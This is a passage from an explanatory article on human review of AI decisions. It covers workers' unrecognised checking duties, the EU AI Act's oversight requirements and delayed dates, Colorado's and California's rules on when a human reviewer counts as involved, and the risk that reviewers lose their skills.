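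It also helps to look for checking that is not formally part of anyone's job. In a survey of nearly 5,000 workers, 59 percent of those who used several AI systems said that delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their work, but only 24 percent said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) uses these figures to argue that recruiters now review AI output even though nobody has defined what a review is. People have a reason to hurry through the checking if their employer measures only their other work.

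### What European and Colorado law require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping those people stay aware of automation bias (Article 14). It also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations can find the date that applies to their systems in the current text of the Act.

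Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare, insurance and essential government services (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes content moderation, so the law would not apply to the work that Meta has handed to AI.

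The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to Staney, who quotes the adopted text, the rules presume that an AI score or ranking influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes whether that person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
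- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the subject-matter expertise for such a review;
- reached a decision that differed from the AI's output.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score but also reviews work samples and interviews everyone. That manager can probably rebut the presumption by providing evidence of the review, but a manager can't rebut it after hiring the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

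If the AI did influence a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain its role. A rejected applicant who asks for a human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist in the review. However, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires organisations to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

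The adopted rules are not yet final, and a court order has paused enforcement of the law until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. California's own rules also start on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they count a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the outcome.

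Colorado's list makes it harder to pass off a quick approval as a review. The requirement for enough time is especially useful, because a company that has cut too many monitors will struggle to meet it. But the list describes the conditions for a good review, and a reviewer with time, authority and expertise could still miss most of the AI's mistakes. Counting disagreements with the AI as evidence of a real review could also encourage employers to overrule it now and then for show.

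The ban on using AI in requested reviews also gives some staff regular practice at judging cases unaided. That practice is lopsided because people ask for a review when a decision went against them. An insurer's staff would get practice at spotting claims that the AI wrongly rejected, but not inflated bills that it paid, because no customer would ask for a review of those.

Neither law sets out how to keep monitors' skills from fading. Gan and Gan note that the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how they stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage without it. The evidence Colorado lists concerns how someone made a particular decision, not how many errors that person would catch. Reactor operators, by contrast, lose their active status if they don't practise, and must pass a test every year.
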